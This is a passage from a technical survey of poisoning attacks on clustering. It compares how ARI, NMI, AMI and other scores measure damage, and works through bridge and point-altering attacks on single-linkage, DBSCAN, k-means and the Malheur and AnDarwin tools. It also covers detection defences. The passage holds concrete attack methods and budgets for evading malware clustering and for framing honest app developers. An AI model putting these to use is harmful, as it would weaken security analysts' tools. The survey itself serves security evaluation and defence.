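The *adjusted Rand index*, ARI, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (P_both − E)/(½(P_ref + P_att) − E), with E = P_ref · P_att/P.

E is the number of pairs we would expect to find together in both clusterings after shuffling the labels at random while keeping the cluster sizes fixed. The merge has only one label, so shuffling changes nothing, E equals P_both, and the ARI is 0. For the split, E is 222.7 and the ARI is (450 − 222.7)/(1,450 − 222.7) = 0.185.

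Agreement can also be worse than chance. *Associativity-Peakiness Metric for Contingency Tables* (2026) gives the range of the ARI in the Python library scikit-learn as −0.5 to 1. Four points are enough to reach the minimum, if one clustering groups them as {1, 2} and {3, 4} and the other groups them as {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

*Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* (Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson, 2026) explains that both the model of chance and the maximum in the denominator are choices. One variant replaces the average of P_ref and P_att with the smaller of the two. It equals 1 whenever one clustering subdivides the other, so it would give the split a perfect score. Some combinations of chance model and maximum fail badly. Lippitt and colleagues construct one whose adjusted score is never positive, although it should average 0 under chance. This matters for attacks because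 they often change the number and sizes of the clusters, which might make other models of chance seem natural.

### Measuring shared information

Mutual information measures how much a point's cluster reveals about its group:

MI = Σ (nᵢⱼ/n) · log( n · nᵢⱼ/(aᵢ · bⱼ) ).

Mutual information (MI) is at most the smaller of the two clusterings' entropies. The entropy H of the reference clustering is −Σ (aᵢ/n) log(aᵢ/n), which is 0.693 for two equal groups, using natural logarithms. The merge has MI = 0, because all points are in the same cluster and knowing a point's cluster gives no information about its group. The split has MI = 0.693, the maximum, because each point's cluster determines its group.

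*Normalised mutual information*, NMI, divides this by a function of the two entropies so that it runs from 0 to 1. Common divisors are their arithmetic mean, geometric mean, maximum and minimum. The split has ten equal clusters and therefore an entropy of 2.303, so these divisors give it an NMI of 0.463, 0.549, 0.301 and 1, respectively. For the merge, the geometric mean and the minimum both give 0/0.

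In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) say that the arithmetic mean is by far the most common divisor for normalized mutual information (NMI). They object to NMI because mutual information (MI) gives high scores to clusterings with too many clusters, and because the usual divisors depend on the clustering under evaluation, which can change which of two clusterings scores higher. If an attack put each of the 100 points in its own cluster, the clustering would be useless, but MI would be at its maximum and the usual NMI would be 0.26.

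Jerdee and colleagues tested the practical effect on artificial networks with known communities. Standard NMI was often highest for a method that found far too many communities, while a corrected score was highest for a version of the same method that didn't. The same bias would understate the damage from an attack that splits clusters into many small pieces, so the reported minimum budget would be too high.

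*Adjusted mutual information*, AMI, subtracts the mutual information expected by chance, E[MI], again with cluster sizes fixed:

AMI = (MI − E[MI])/(divisor − E[MI]).

It gives 0 both for the merge and for 100 single-point clusters. Cinà and colleagues and Villani and colleagues print the formula with the larger of the two entropies as the divisor, which gives the split a score of 0.286. Dividing by their arithmetic mean would give 0.445.

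Jerdee and colleagues point out that AMI's chance correction averages mostly over nearly uniform contingency tables, while real ones are often far from uniform. They prefer to subtract the information needed to describe the contingency table, then divide by the value for a perfect match. Their formula gives the 100 single-point clusters a score of 0, as it should, but gives the split about 0.92. The formula makes sense for measuring how much the clusters reveal about the groups, but it is a poor choice for an analyst who has to investigate every cluster by hand and now has ten instead of two.

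### How the scores disagree

| Score | Merge | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Matched accuracy | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Purity | 0.50 | 1 |
| Purity, from groups to clusters | 1 | 0.20 |
| F-measure | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Rand index | 0.495 | 0.596 |
| ARI | 0 | 0.185 |
| NMI, arithmetic mean | 0 | 0.463 |
| NMI, geometric mean | undefined | 0.549 |
| NMI, maximum | 0 | 0.301 |
| AMI, maximum | 0 | 0.286 |
| Frobenius distance (higher is worse) | 70.7 | 63.2 |

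With a threshold of 0.5, both attacks break the clustering under matched accuracy, ARI and AMI. Only the merge breaks it under the Rand index or purity, and only the split breaks it under the F-measure. Under NMI, whether the split breaks it depends on the divisor. Matched accuracy and ARI give the same result at 0.5, but they rank the attacks in opposite orders, so their results differ at lower thresholds. Only the split breaks the clustering under matched accuracy at 0.3, and only the merge does under ARI at 0.1.

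Two attacks with the same ARI can differ widely on other scores. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (Gates, 2025) compares one clustering of 100 points with three others, all with clusters of 60, 20 and 20. The Rand index is 0.677 and the ARI 0.342 in all three comparisons, but the NMI is 0.218, 0.386 and 0.598. The cluster sizes are identical, so NMI's divisor can't explain the differences. Matched accuracy, worked out from the same tables, is 0.69, 0.72 and 0.60, so the clustering with the highest NMI has the lowest accuracy. If these were three attacks, and an attack succeeded when the score fell below 0.5, all three would succeed by ARI, the first two by NMI, and none by matched accuracy.

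Gates attributes the disagreement to how the scores assign weight. Pair-counting scores weight every pair equally, and a large cluster contains a disproportionate number of pairs. Mutual information gives extra weight to overlaps that would be rare by chance, which often involve small clusters.

This matters a great deal for malware, where families vary in size. If a dataset has one family of 900 samples and two of 50 each, an attack that merges the two small families makes them indistinguishable, yet the ARI is still 0.98 and matched accuracy 0.95. AMI (with the maximum as divisor) falls to 0.82. Cinà and colleagues chose AMI partly because it copes well with clusters of unequal size, which their attack can create by moving points out of one cluster. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* notes that there is no consensus on whether a score *should* give small clusters as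 much weight as large ones. The choice depends on whether the user cares about points or about clusters.

Indices often rank clusterings differently on real data, not just in constructed examples. *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* (Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova, 2019) ran 8 clustering algorithms on 16 real datasets and compared the algorithms in pairs, using each index to determine which scored better. ARI and NMI ranked the pair differently in 15.7% of cases. ARI and variation of information, a distance based on entropy, did so in 37.6%.

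Gösgens and colleagues also checked scores against user preferences at a news aggregator that was choosing between two algorithms for grouping articles into events. Merging two events could hide an important story, while splitting one would show it twice. The first algorithm did better on AMI (0.78 against 0.75) and the second on ARI (0.62 against 0.60). In a live experiment, users preferred the second. This single comparison is weak evidence for ARI in general, but it shows that a reasonable-looking score can be higher for the worse algorithm.

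Their theoretical analysis favours a less familiar score, the correlation between two lists that record whether each pair of points is together. It is 0.32 for the split but undefined for the merge, because a list in which every pair is together has no variation. This is awkward for a damage score, since some attacks do merge everything.

It therefore helps to report the direction of the damage alongside a single score. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues did this with two counts. Let Cᵢⱼ be 1 if original cluster i and final cluster j share at least one point, and 0 otherwise. Then

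Split = maxᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ and Merge = maxⱼ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ.

Split is the largest number of final clusters that share points with any one original cluster, and Merge is the largest number of original clusters that share points with any one final cluster. In the example, the merge has Split 1 and Merge 2, while the split has Split 5 and Merge 1. Both counts can exaggerate the damage because they include clusters that share only a single point. If one of the 100 points moved to the other group's cluster, both counts would be 2, although matched accuracy would be 0.99.

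The published values don't fit these formulas. A maximum of whole numbers is a whole number, so an average over five runs must be a multiple of 0.2, but the paper reports five-run averages such as a Merge of 1.02 for the digits. Biggio and colleagues probably averaged over clusters instead of taking the maximum. Their digits results are consistent with this, since three original clusters in 34 pieces each make 102 overlaps, which average 1.02 over 100 final clusters.

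Ordinary purity falls when groups are merged, and the version that maps groups to clusters falls when they are split. Neither changes much because of a single stray point, so the two together are a good alternative to Split and Merge. Publishing the contingency table is better still, because a reader can use it to compute every score in this comparison except the original centroid index, which needs the centres.

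### Clean output or true labels as the reference

A score against the algorithm's own clean output measures how much the attack changed the clustering, while a score against the true labels measures how useful the result still is. With the clean output as the reference, the security evaluation curve starts at 1 if the algorithm gives the same result every time. With the true labels, it starts at the algorithm's score on clean data, so if that score is 0.48 and the threshold is 0.5, the minimum budget is zero.

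The clean output is the natural reference when the true labels are unknown, as is usual in clustering. It can be misleading if the clean clustering was poor, because an attack might then change the output considerably without making it less useful, or might even improve it.

Biggio and colleagues (2013) and Villani and colleagues (2024) scored damage against the clean output. The 2014 malware study measured both the Frobenius distance from the clean output and the F-measure against malware families. For the newer data, the family names came from a commercial antivirus scanner. Attacks that maximised the distance without using the family names lowered the F-measure about as much as an attack that targeted it directly, so the choice of reference made little difference for that tool and those datasets.

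It isn't always clear which reference a paper used. Cinà and colleagues' formula compares the output before and after the attack. But they also say that neural network features gave better initial AMI on CIFAR-10. At least that comparison must use the true labels, because the initial AMI against the clean output would be 1 with any features.

With some scores, the damage measured against the clean output puts bounds on the damage measured against the truth. One minus the matched accuracy is the smallest share of points that would have to be deleted to make two clusterings identical. Deleting the points that separate the truth from the clean output, along with those that separate the clean output from the attacked one, makes all three identical on the remaining points. The attacked output's error against the truth is therefore at most the sum of the other two errors, and by the same argument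 at least their difference. If the clean output matches the truth with accuracy 0.95, and the attacked output matches the clean one with accuracy 0.60, then the attacked output matches the truth with accuracy between 0.55 and 0.65. An analyst with only a rough idea of how good the clean clustering was can still bound the real damage. The same bounds hold for the Frobenius distance, and for one minus NMI when the divisor is the maximum entropy.

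### Injected, altered and noise points

The reference clustering doesn't include the injected points, so scoring them requires inventing a group for them, which can badly distort the score in either direction. Suppose k-means with K = 2 runs on the two groups of 50, and 20 distant injected points make the groups merge. The ARI on the clean points is 0. If the injected points are counted as a third group, the ARI rises to 0.37, because k-means has put exactly those points in their own cluster.

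The opposite error is to report damage when the injected points do no harm. Suppose 20 injected points each form their own cluster and both original groups stay intact. If the scorer labels the injected points with the groups they imitate, matched accuracy falls to 0.83, even though no clean point has changed cluster.

Altered points are harder to handle because they appear in the reference clustering. Cinà and colleagues, like Villani and colleagues, compute the score over the whole dataset, including altered points. Consider an attack on 800 ankle boots and 800 shirts that alters 200 boots until the algorithm groups them with the shirts. If the algorithm had grouped the clean data perfectly and no other point moves, the AMI falls to 0.55 over all 1,600 images but stays at 1 over the 1,400 unaltered images.

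An attacker who wanted to hide those 200 boots has succeeded completely, but the score of 0.55 is the wrong measure of how much the attack damaged the grouping of everyone else's data. Papers on altering attacks could easily report both this score and the one on clean points. Without the score on clean points, a low score may reflect only the number of points altered.

Software usually gives all the noise points from DBSCAN or HDBSCAN* the same label, so a score computed directly from the labels counts noise as one more cluster. Villani and colleagues noticed that this inflates AMI, because two points from the same cluster that both become noise are still counted as being together. They therefore gave every noise point its own label before scoring.

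The choice of noise labels can change the score greatly. If an attack turned one of the two groups of 50 entirely into noise and left the other intact, giving all noise points the same label would produce an AMI of 1, the same as if there were no damage. Giving each noise point its own label would produce an AMI of 0.15. Leaving noise points out of the score would hide the damage as a shared label does, because the remaining 50 points are still in one cluster.

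Separate labels also have a drawback, because they treat each point the algorithm left ungrouped as a cluster of one. An analyst may mind an ungrouped point less than one placed in the wrong family. Reporting the share of noise points before and after the attack, next to the AMI, lets readers judge for themselves and compare the results with papers that handled noise differently.

### Setting the threshold

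The threshold should depend on what the clustering is used for, but a score between 0 and 1 rarely corresponds to anything a user would recognise. Fränti shows that the same value can mean different things on different datasets. On one artificial dataset with 100 clusters, a result with 18 misplaced clusters had an NMI of 0.96. On another, a result with every cluster in the right place had an NMI of 0.94, because the clusters overlapped and some boundary points were assigned to the wrong one. A threshold of 0.95 would accept the result with 18 misplaced clusters and reject the one with none.

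The score and threshold are easier to choose once the harm is identified. If an analyst writes one detection signature per cluster, merging two families is harmful because one signature then has to cover both. Splitting a family mainly produces redundant signatures. This analyst could set a threshold on purity, or count the clustering as broken once a given number of families no longer have their own cluster. An analyst with a fixed number of hours to inspect clusters would worry more about splits. If the score has to be ARI or AMI, the analyst can simulate the least harm that would matter, such as merging the two smallest important families, and use the resulting score as the threshold.

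The threshold must also lie below the scores that the algorithm produces when rerun on clean data. k-means usually starts from randomly chosen centres and can settle on different clusterings of the same data. Biggio and colleagues remark that this makes it almost impossible to predict reliably how its output will change when the data changes. It also means the score against an earlier clean run can fall below 1 with no attack. If ordinary reruns sometimes score 0.85, a threshold of 0.9 gives a minimum budget of zero on those runs.

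You can find the safe range by fixing one clean run as the reference, rerunning the algorithm on the same clean data with new random starts, and scoring each rerun against the reference. The threshold should then sit below the lowest score. With 99 reruns, a further clean run has at most a 1 in 100 chance of scoring lower than all of them, because each of the 100 runs is equally likely to score lowest. With only 9 reruns, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

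Even a 1% chance that a run falls below the threshold by luck is a problem when a search chooses the attack. Cinà and colleagues' search makes 110 queries and keeps the best candidate. If each query used a new random start and no candidate had any real effect, the chance that at least one would fall below the threshold is 1 − 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 67%. Rerunning the algorithm on the winning attack with fresh random starts and reporting the median score corrects for this. Medians vary less than single runs, so the threshold can also be higher, provided the clean reruns are summarised in the same way.

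Single-linkage gives the same result every time on the same data (apart from ties), so rerunning it doesn't help in choosing a threshold. A useful control is to add as many ordinary new samples as the attacker would add, repeat this many times with different samples each time, and look at the scores. If 25 ordinary malware samples often lower the score to 0.85, then reaching 0.85 with 25 crafted ones doesn't show that crafting them helped. The budget is still a valid upper bound, since an attacker may submit ordinary samples, but it reflects a clustering that was already unstable.

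Different users will want different thresholds, so reporting budgets for several thresholds, or the whole security evaluation curve, is more useful than reporting a single minimum budget. This needs no extra attack runs if the experimenter has kept the outputs. The choice of score matters less during the search than afterwards. On FashionMNIST, attacks that optimised ARI, AMI or the Frobenius distance did about the same damage, so an experimenter can search with whichever score is convenient, then rescore the saved clusterings with the one that matches the harm.

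## Running attacks that add points

Most attacks that add points to a clustering use them to build bridges between clusters. Researchers developed these attacks for single-linkage in 2013, and for complete-linkage, DBSCAN and a working malware tool over the next two years. Newer attacks, such as Villani and colleagues' *Sonic*, tend to alter existing points instead, so the older results are still the main evidence on how many added points are needed to degrade a clustering. The number depends on the gap between the clusters, how close two points must be for the algorithm to link them, and how the analyst chooses the number of clusters.

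### Why one point can join two clusters

Single-linkage compares two clusters only by the distance between their closest points. Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* calls this criterion local because the more distant parts of the clusters don't affect the merge.

Suppose the analyst cuts the dendrogram at a distance c, and two clusters are separated by a larger gap, g. A point halfway across leaves two gaps of g/2. If g is at most 2c, the new point links to both clusters and they become one. A wider gap takes a chain of evenly spaced points, and the smallest number that will do is

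m = ⌈g/c⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A gap of 10 with a cut at 2.4 takes 4 points.

When there are many clusters, the attacker also has to decide which gaps to close. Biggio and colleagues mapped the damage that one added point would do at each position in a two-dimensional dataset. It peaked between clusters that were close together, so their search considers only such positions:

1. Run the clustering and get k clusters.
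2. Take the k − 1 links that the cut removed from the dendrogram. These are the shortest connections between the clusters.
3. Put a candidate point at the middle of each link.
4. Add the candidate that does the most damage, then start again.

The search is greedy. It picks the best next point without planning ahead, which can waste points. To close the gap of 10 with a cut at 2.4, it would put a point at the middle, then one at the middle of each half. That leaves four gaps of 2.5, all slightly too wide, so it would need four more points, for a total of seven when four would be enough.

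Biggio and colleagues tried three ways to estimate the damage in step 4. *Bridge (Best)* reruns the clustering for each of the k − 1 candidates, which could take 893 runs for the ten points added to the handwritten digits.

*Bridge (Hard)* chooses a point without running the clustering. It assumes that each candidate will join the two clusters beside it and calculates the resulting damage. If the clusters have a and b members, the first merge wrongly joins a · b pairs, so the Frobenius distance would be √(2ab). Hard therefore starts with the link between the largest clusters, even if one point can't close the gap.

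*Bridge (Soft)* makes the same assumption but gives each point a probability of belonging to each cluster. Biggio and colleagues' formula for the probability that x belongs to cluster C simplifies to

p(C | x) = Σ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/h) over the members of C, divided by the same sum over all points.

h controls how quickly the influence of other points fades with distance, and Biggio and colleagues set it to the average distance between points. In their formula, a small h makes the probabilities nearly all-or-nothing, although they say a large h does. The smoother score can favour a bridge that takes several points to finish, which is how Soft overtook Best on the malware data.

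### How the cut rule changes the damage

The 2013 experiments used a favourable cut rule instead of a fixed cut. After each added point, the algorithm returned the clustering closest to the clean one, choosing from those whose number of clusters fell within a set range.

In a small example, eight points lie on a line, in a left cluster at 0, 1, 2 and 6 and a right cluster at 13, 14, 15 and 16. The largest gap within a cluster is 4 and the gap between the clusters is 7, so cutting at a distance of 5 separates them correctly. The attacker adds one point at 9.5, which splits the gap between the clusters into two gaps of 3.5.

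| Cut after the attack | Grouping of the clean points | Pairs changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | {0, 1, 2}, {6}, {13, 14, 15, 16} | 3 |
| 3.75 | {0, 1, 2}, {6, 13, 14, 15, 16} | 7 |
| 5 | all eight together | 16 |

An analyst who keeps the cut at 5 gets a single cluster. The favourable rule moves the cut down to 3, which keeps the two sides apart but splits one point off the left cluster. If the left cluster had no internal gap wider than 3.5, the rule would undo the attack completely.

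In the 2013 results, bridges designed to merge clusters mostly broke them into pieces. A bridge lowers the height at which two clusters merge, so the algorithm has to cut lower to keep them apart. The lower cut then splits any cluster with an internal gap wider than the cut height.

A real system must choose a cut without knowing the clean clustering. In the malware experiment, Biggio and colleagues chose the initial clusters with the Davies–Bouldin index, which scores how compact and well separated clusters are. An analyst could also use that index on poisoned data, but might get a much worse cut than with the favourable rule.

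### The 2013 experiments

Biggio and colleagues ran each experiment five times on different random samples, with an attacker who had perfect knowledge. The artificial data were two-dimensional points in banana-shaped groups, the malware was collected in March 2010, and the digits were images of 0s, 1s and 6s. In the table, Split is roughly the number of pieces per original cluster, and Merge is roughly the number of original clusters per final cluster.

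| | Artificial | Malware | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean points | 80 | 475 | 990 |
| Points added | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Features | 2 | 6 | 784 |
| Clusters before | 4 | about 9 | 3 |
| Clusters after | 7–14 | about 20–25 | 100 |
| Split, random points | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Split, Best | 2.40 | 1.49 | 33.9 |
| Split, Soft | 3.85 | 2.76 | 33.9 |
| Merge, random points | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Merge, Best | 1.40 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
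| Merge, Soft | 1.22 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The cluster counts after the attack are for the more effective methods. Biggio and colleagues mention 3 initial clusters when discussing the malware results, but this is probably a slip for 9. Splitting 9 clusters into an average of 2.76 pieces each gives about 25 pieces, which fits the 20 to 25 clusters they report, while splitting 3 would give only about 8.

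Random placement did substantial damage only in two dimensions, where a random point has a fair chance of landing between clusters. Choosing the best of k − 1 random points worked better than using a single random point there, but had no effect on the digits. On the malware data, each random point formed its own cluster, so the number of clusters rose while the grouping of the clean samples stayed the same. A rising cluster count is therefore not evidence of damage by itself.

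Bridges did the most damage on the digits. Adding about two points, or 0.2% of the data, damaged the clustering heavily and almost immediately raised the number of clusters to the permitted maximum of 100. The first two bridge images looked like mixtures of a 0 with a 6 and a 1 with a 6. By the tenth, the search was adding points among the 0s, which had no further effect because the number of clusters was already at its maximum.

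Unlike a random image, the midpoint of two real images is close to both. Biggio and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional data resists random points and is much more vulnerable to well-chosen ones. This is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in size, number of clusters and the gaps between clusters, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of dimension. The digits were also unusually uniform. To make the clean data form three clusters, Biggio and colleagues kept the 700 images of each digit closest to the average and sampled 330 of those.

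They also conclude that the final digit clusters were almost pure, since Merge was only 1.02. That average gives a cluster of one image the same weight as a cluster of 900. Split and Merge together imply about 102 overlaps between the 3 original clusters and the 100 final ones, and two very different outcomes fit this total:

- One huge cluster contains images of all three digits, and 99 fragments are pure.
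- Each digit keeps one large cluster, two of these contain a stray image of another digit, and 97 fragments are pure.

If every fragment were a single image, matched accuracy would be about 0.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

The attack probably merged the digits, so 1.02 is poor evidence that the clusters stayed pure. If a cluster contains all 990 images, removing one image correctly separates it from 660 images of other digits and wrongly separates it from 329 of its own. The favourable cut rule would therefore keep splitting off images until it reached the limit of 100 clusters, which is where it stopped. If some cut with fewer than 100 clusters had separated the digits, the rule would normally have chosen it.

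### Malheur

In 2014, Biggio and colleagues tested bridges on Malheur, a tool that analysts use. Five times, they split each malware collection in half at random, used one half to choose the cut, and attacked the clustering of the other half. The older collection had 3,131 samples and the newer one had 657 from five families, so the attacked halves had about 1,565 and 329 samples.

Malheur records the system calls a program makes. In the configuration they attacked, each feature showed whether a particular kind of event occurred, and the tool scaled every vector to length 1. If two programs have a and b features and share s of them, the distance between them is

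√(2 − 2s/√(ab)).

The attacker could only add features to existing malware, so the search couldn't place a point exactly midway along a link. Instead, it copied the program at one end and added features from the program at the other end until the copy was as close to equidistant from both as possible. It discarded any candidate identical to an existing point.

Suppose two programs have 10 features each and share 8. They are 0.63 apart, so the average cut for the older data, 0.49, keeps them separate. Adding a copy of one program with the other's two extra features joins them, because the copy is 0.42 from each. A true midpoint would be 0.32 from each, which is further below the cut.

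Yes-or-no features generally make wide gaps more expensive to bridge. Before scaling, the distance between two programs is the square root of the number of features on which they differ, so halving the number of differences divides the distance by only about 1.4. The smallest chain then needs about

m = ⌈(g/c)²⌉ − 1

points. When the gap is three times the cut, that is 8 points, compared with 2 when features can take any value. Scaling changes the exact numbers, but the squared distance is still roughly proportional to the number of added features when that number is small.

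Even so, Biggio and colleagues report that 3% of poisoning samples, about 47 programs, can completely subvert the clustering of the older data. Adding only 2%, about 31 programs, reduced the number of clusters from 40 to 5. That is 35 fewer clusters, so some of the added programs must have merged more than two clusters at once. Hard and Soft needed a somewhat larger share of samples than Best for similar results. Random additions to random malware samples had no effect on the Frobenius distance or the F-measure.

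The bridges merged clusters this time instead of fragmenting them, probably because the cut was fixed. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues describe the favourable rule again, but also choosing the cut in advance to maximise the F-measure. The collapse to one cluster is consistent only with the fixed cut. Merging 40 clusters of equal size into one would get about 98% of pairs wrong, compared with about 2% for leaving every sample on its own, so the favourable rule would never choose a single cluster. The 2014 budgets are therefore closer to what an attacker would need against a real system, but lack the safety margin of the 2013 budgets.

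Two conditions made the attack easier. First, the attacker knew the cut. Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker who didn't know it could assume a lower value and use more points. Second, they switched off Malheur's time-saving option, which clusters a small set of representative samples instead of all the data. That option works like a preliminary round of complete-linkage clustering, and attacking it would have required a substantially different method.

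### Complete-linkage

Complete-linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their farthest members. Adding a point in the gap can't reduce that distance, so an ordinary bridge doesn't work, but an attacker can still change the order of the merges.

For example, take four points at 0, 40, 90 and 95. The algorithm first joins 90 and 95, then 0 and 40, which gives two clusters. If the attacker adds a point at 60, the algorithm joins it to 40, because they are only 20 apart. The largest distance from this pair to the point at 0 is 60, but to the cluster at 90 and 95 it is only 55, so the pair joins that cluster. This moves the point at 40 into the other cluster and leaves the point at 0 alone.

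In *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering*, Biggio, Bulò and colleagues (2014) designed an attack for this algorithm and found it effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits. Switching from single-linkage to complete-linkage therefore doesn't make a system safe, although the attacker must search differently for points to add. Single-linkage budgets don't carry over, because the width of the gap between two clusters no longer determines whether they merge.

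### DBSCAN

In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) attacked AnDarwin, a tool that looks for plagiarised Android apps. Its developers had collected 265,000 apps from 17 markets. AnDarwin represents each app as a set of code features and uses DBSCAN to group apps that are likely copies of one another. If a cluster contains apps by more than one author, at least one of those authors has probably copied.

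An attacker who joins two unrelated clusters can therefore make honest developers look like plagiarists. In a white paper of the same title, Crussell and Kegelmeyer call this a confidence attack, because the false alarms may waste the defender's time or lead them to abandon the tool.

AnDarwin measures how alike two apps are by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two apps are neighbours if their similarity is at least T. To build a bridge, the attacker starts with an app from one cluster and gradually swaps its features for those of an app in the other. If both apps have the same number of features and each step swaps a share x of them, the similarity between successive apps is

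(1 − x)/(1 + x).

Setting this equal to T gives x = (1 − T)/(1 + T). If the two original apps have nothing in common, the attacker has to swap every feature, which takes 1/x steps and 1/x − 1 new apps:

m = (1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1.

At T = 0.8, the chain takes 8 apps. If the two original apps already share half their features, it takes only 4, after rounding up. Jaccard similarity also limits how many apps the chain can need, because two apps can't share fewer than zero features, whereas a gap measured in ordinary distance can be arbitrarily wide.

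DBSCAN also requires a minimum number of neighbours, MinPts, before a point can extend a cluster. The simple chain works when MinPts is 2 or 3. Crussell and Kegelmeyer, in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, cover larger odd values by packing the chain more tightly, so that each app has k = (MinPts − 1)/2 neighbours on either side. They replace T in the formula with its k-th root. The result is almost exactly k(1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1, so the cost grows roughly in proportion to MinPts − 1. Rounded up, the numbers of added apps are:

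| T | MinPts 3 | MinPts 5 | MinPts 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 17 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37 | 75 |

The attacker may need up to 2 · MinPts more apps to ensure both ends of the chain have enough neighbours. Linking apps of very different sizes also takes more added apps, because the attacker first has to enlarge the smaller one, and each new app can have at most 1/T times as many features as the last. At T = 0.8, growing from 100 features to 1,000 takes about 11 apps. All the added features can come from the larger app, so by then the enlarged app is similar enough to it to be its neighbour.

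Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested the attack on 273 randomly chosen clusters containing 1,394 apps, and plotted the damage for up to roughly 1,200 added apps. The clusters had about five apps each, so at T = 0.8 a full-length bridge would use 8 apps to join two clusters that together contain about 10. The attack on Malheur needed far fewer additions, since one added program removed about one cluster. However, Crussell and Kegelmeyer found that a few merges were enough to greatly reduce the accuracy of plagiarism detection.

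One study compared nine ways of choosing which clusters to merge, including at random, by size and by similarity. ARI fell much faster than AMI as the attacker added apps, so a threshold of 0.5 on ARI would give a smaller minimum budget than the same threshold on AMI.

The attack clusters the data once and plans all its bridges from that result, so a bridge might accidentally join a third cluster, and the attacker could later add points for a merge that had already happened. Crussell and Kegelmeyer added the bridges one at a time and found that each reduced the number of clusters by exactly one. They attribute this to how sparse the app features are, and suggest that in denser data, accidental merges might reduce the number of points the attack needs.

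### Detecting bridges

The analyst can make bridges longer by raising T or MinPts, but then AnDarwin misses more plagiarised apps. Crussell and Kegelmeyer instead trained a classifier to recognise added points. The defender attacks part of the data, measures in several ways how unusual each point is, and trains the classifier on those measurements. The defender then removes whatever the classifier flags and clusters the rest.

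Training on as few as five simulated merges led to near-perfect recovery. The defence worked well as long as the defender assumed less tampering than had occurred. It was less stable after many merges when the attacker started with the clusters that contained the largest number of original apps.

In all these tests, the defender trained on the same method of choosing clusters that the attacker used. Crussell and Kegelmeyer acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to know that method in advance. An attacker who knew about the classifier might also design less unusual points, perhaps by using a longer chain, so the tests don't show how much the defence raises the minimum budget.

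Guralnik, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Hierarchical Malware Classification Systems*, propose a check that doesn't depend on a particular attack. They define an entropy that measures how much structure a dendrogram contains, and reject new samples that change this entropy abruptly. They reason that an added sample can change the entropy a lot only by altering the broad structure of the hierarchy.

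The entropy depends on which clusters merge and in what order, but not on the distances at which they merge, so a well-placed bridge can change the clustering while barely changing the entropy. If 100 points form two groups of 50 with no finer structure, Guralnik and colleagues' formula gives an entropy of 0.679. Adding one point halfway between the groups raises it to 0.682, which is unlikely to trigger an alarm. But the added point also halves the distance at which the groups merge, so an analyst who cuts the dendrogram at three quarters of the original gap gets one cluster instead of two. Monitoring the merge distances as well would detect this bridge.

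## Running attacks that alter existing points

Altering a point removes it from one place and adds it in another, and both changes can affect how an algorithm groups the unaltered points. Researchers have used this effect in attacks since 2019, altering anywhere from one point to several hundred. Most of these attacks work even if the attacker doesn't know which algorithm the analyst runs.

### Moving one point

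In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra alter a single point so that untouched points change cluster. They call these *spill-over* points. The attack deals with two clusters at a time:

1. Find the centre of the cluster that should gain points.
2. In the other cluster, choose the point nearest to that centre.
3. Search for the change to this point that most increases the Frobenius distance from the clean clustering, keeping the change to each feature within a limit.

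The search in step 3 fits a smooth surface to the results so far and uses it to choose the next change to test. Chhabra and colleagues report that this worked much better than a genetic algorithm.

They also give an argument for why the attack can work on k-means. Suppose cluster 1 has n₁ points and centre c₁, and cluster 2 has centre c₂. The attacker takes a point x on the side of cluster 1 that faces cluster 2, and moves it exactly to c₂. The centre of cluster 2 stays put, because adding a point at the mean doesn't change the mean. Cluster 1 has lost x, so its centre shifts away from where x was:

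c₁′ = c₁ − (x − c₁)/(n₁ − 1).

An untouched point y on the same side of cluster 1 is now farther from its own centre. Let α be the amount by which y's squared distance to c₂ originally exceeded its squared distance to c₁. After the attack, y is closer to c₂ if

α < ‖x − c₁‖²/(n₁ − 1)² + 2⟨y − c₁, x − c₁⟩/(n₁ − 1),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree. k-means can't keep y in cluster 1 in that case, so the old grouping can't survive.

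The condition on y is the hard one to meet, because its right-hand side is tiny for large clusters. Suppose the points lie on a line, with 101 points centred on 0 and 99 centred on 10, so the boundary is at 5. Moving a point from 4 to 10 shifts the first centre to −0.04 and the boundary to 4.98. At first, only points between 4.98 and 5 switch clusters. Each switch moves the centres again and may cause others, but if there are no points in that band, none switch. The theorem therefore states only that spill-over points *may* exist.

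Moving x all the way to c₂ simplifies the algebra, but a shorter move can do more damage. If the attacker moves the point from 4 only to 6, it still joins the second cluster and pulls that cluster's centre back to 9.96. The boundary shifts to 4.96, twice as far as with the full move.

If both clusters had ten times as many points, the band would be about ten times narrower and the points in it ten times denser. One altered point would therefore cause about the same number of initial switches, but they would make up only a tenth as large a share of the data. For this kind of attack on k-means, the minimum budget for a given score should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

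A second theorem concerns an attacker who knows the analyst's distance measure only approximately, with an error of at most ζ. The proof shows that, under the true measure, y's distance to the second centre minus its distance to the first exceeds −(γ + 2ζ), where γ is a non-negative term for how far the centres differ. The point y switches only if this difference is negative. The bound allows a negative difference but doesn't guarantee one, so the theorem doesn't establish that the attack still works despite the error.

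### Keeping the altered point from looking like an outlier

Chhabra and colleagues limit the change using *Mahalanobis depth*, which measures how central a point is in a cluster. For a cluster with mean x̄ and covariance matrix Σ, the depth of x is

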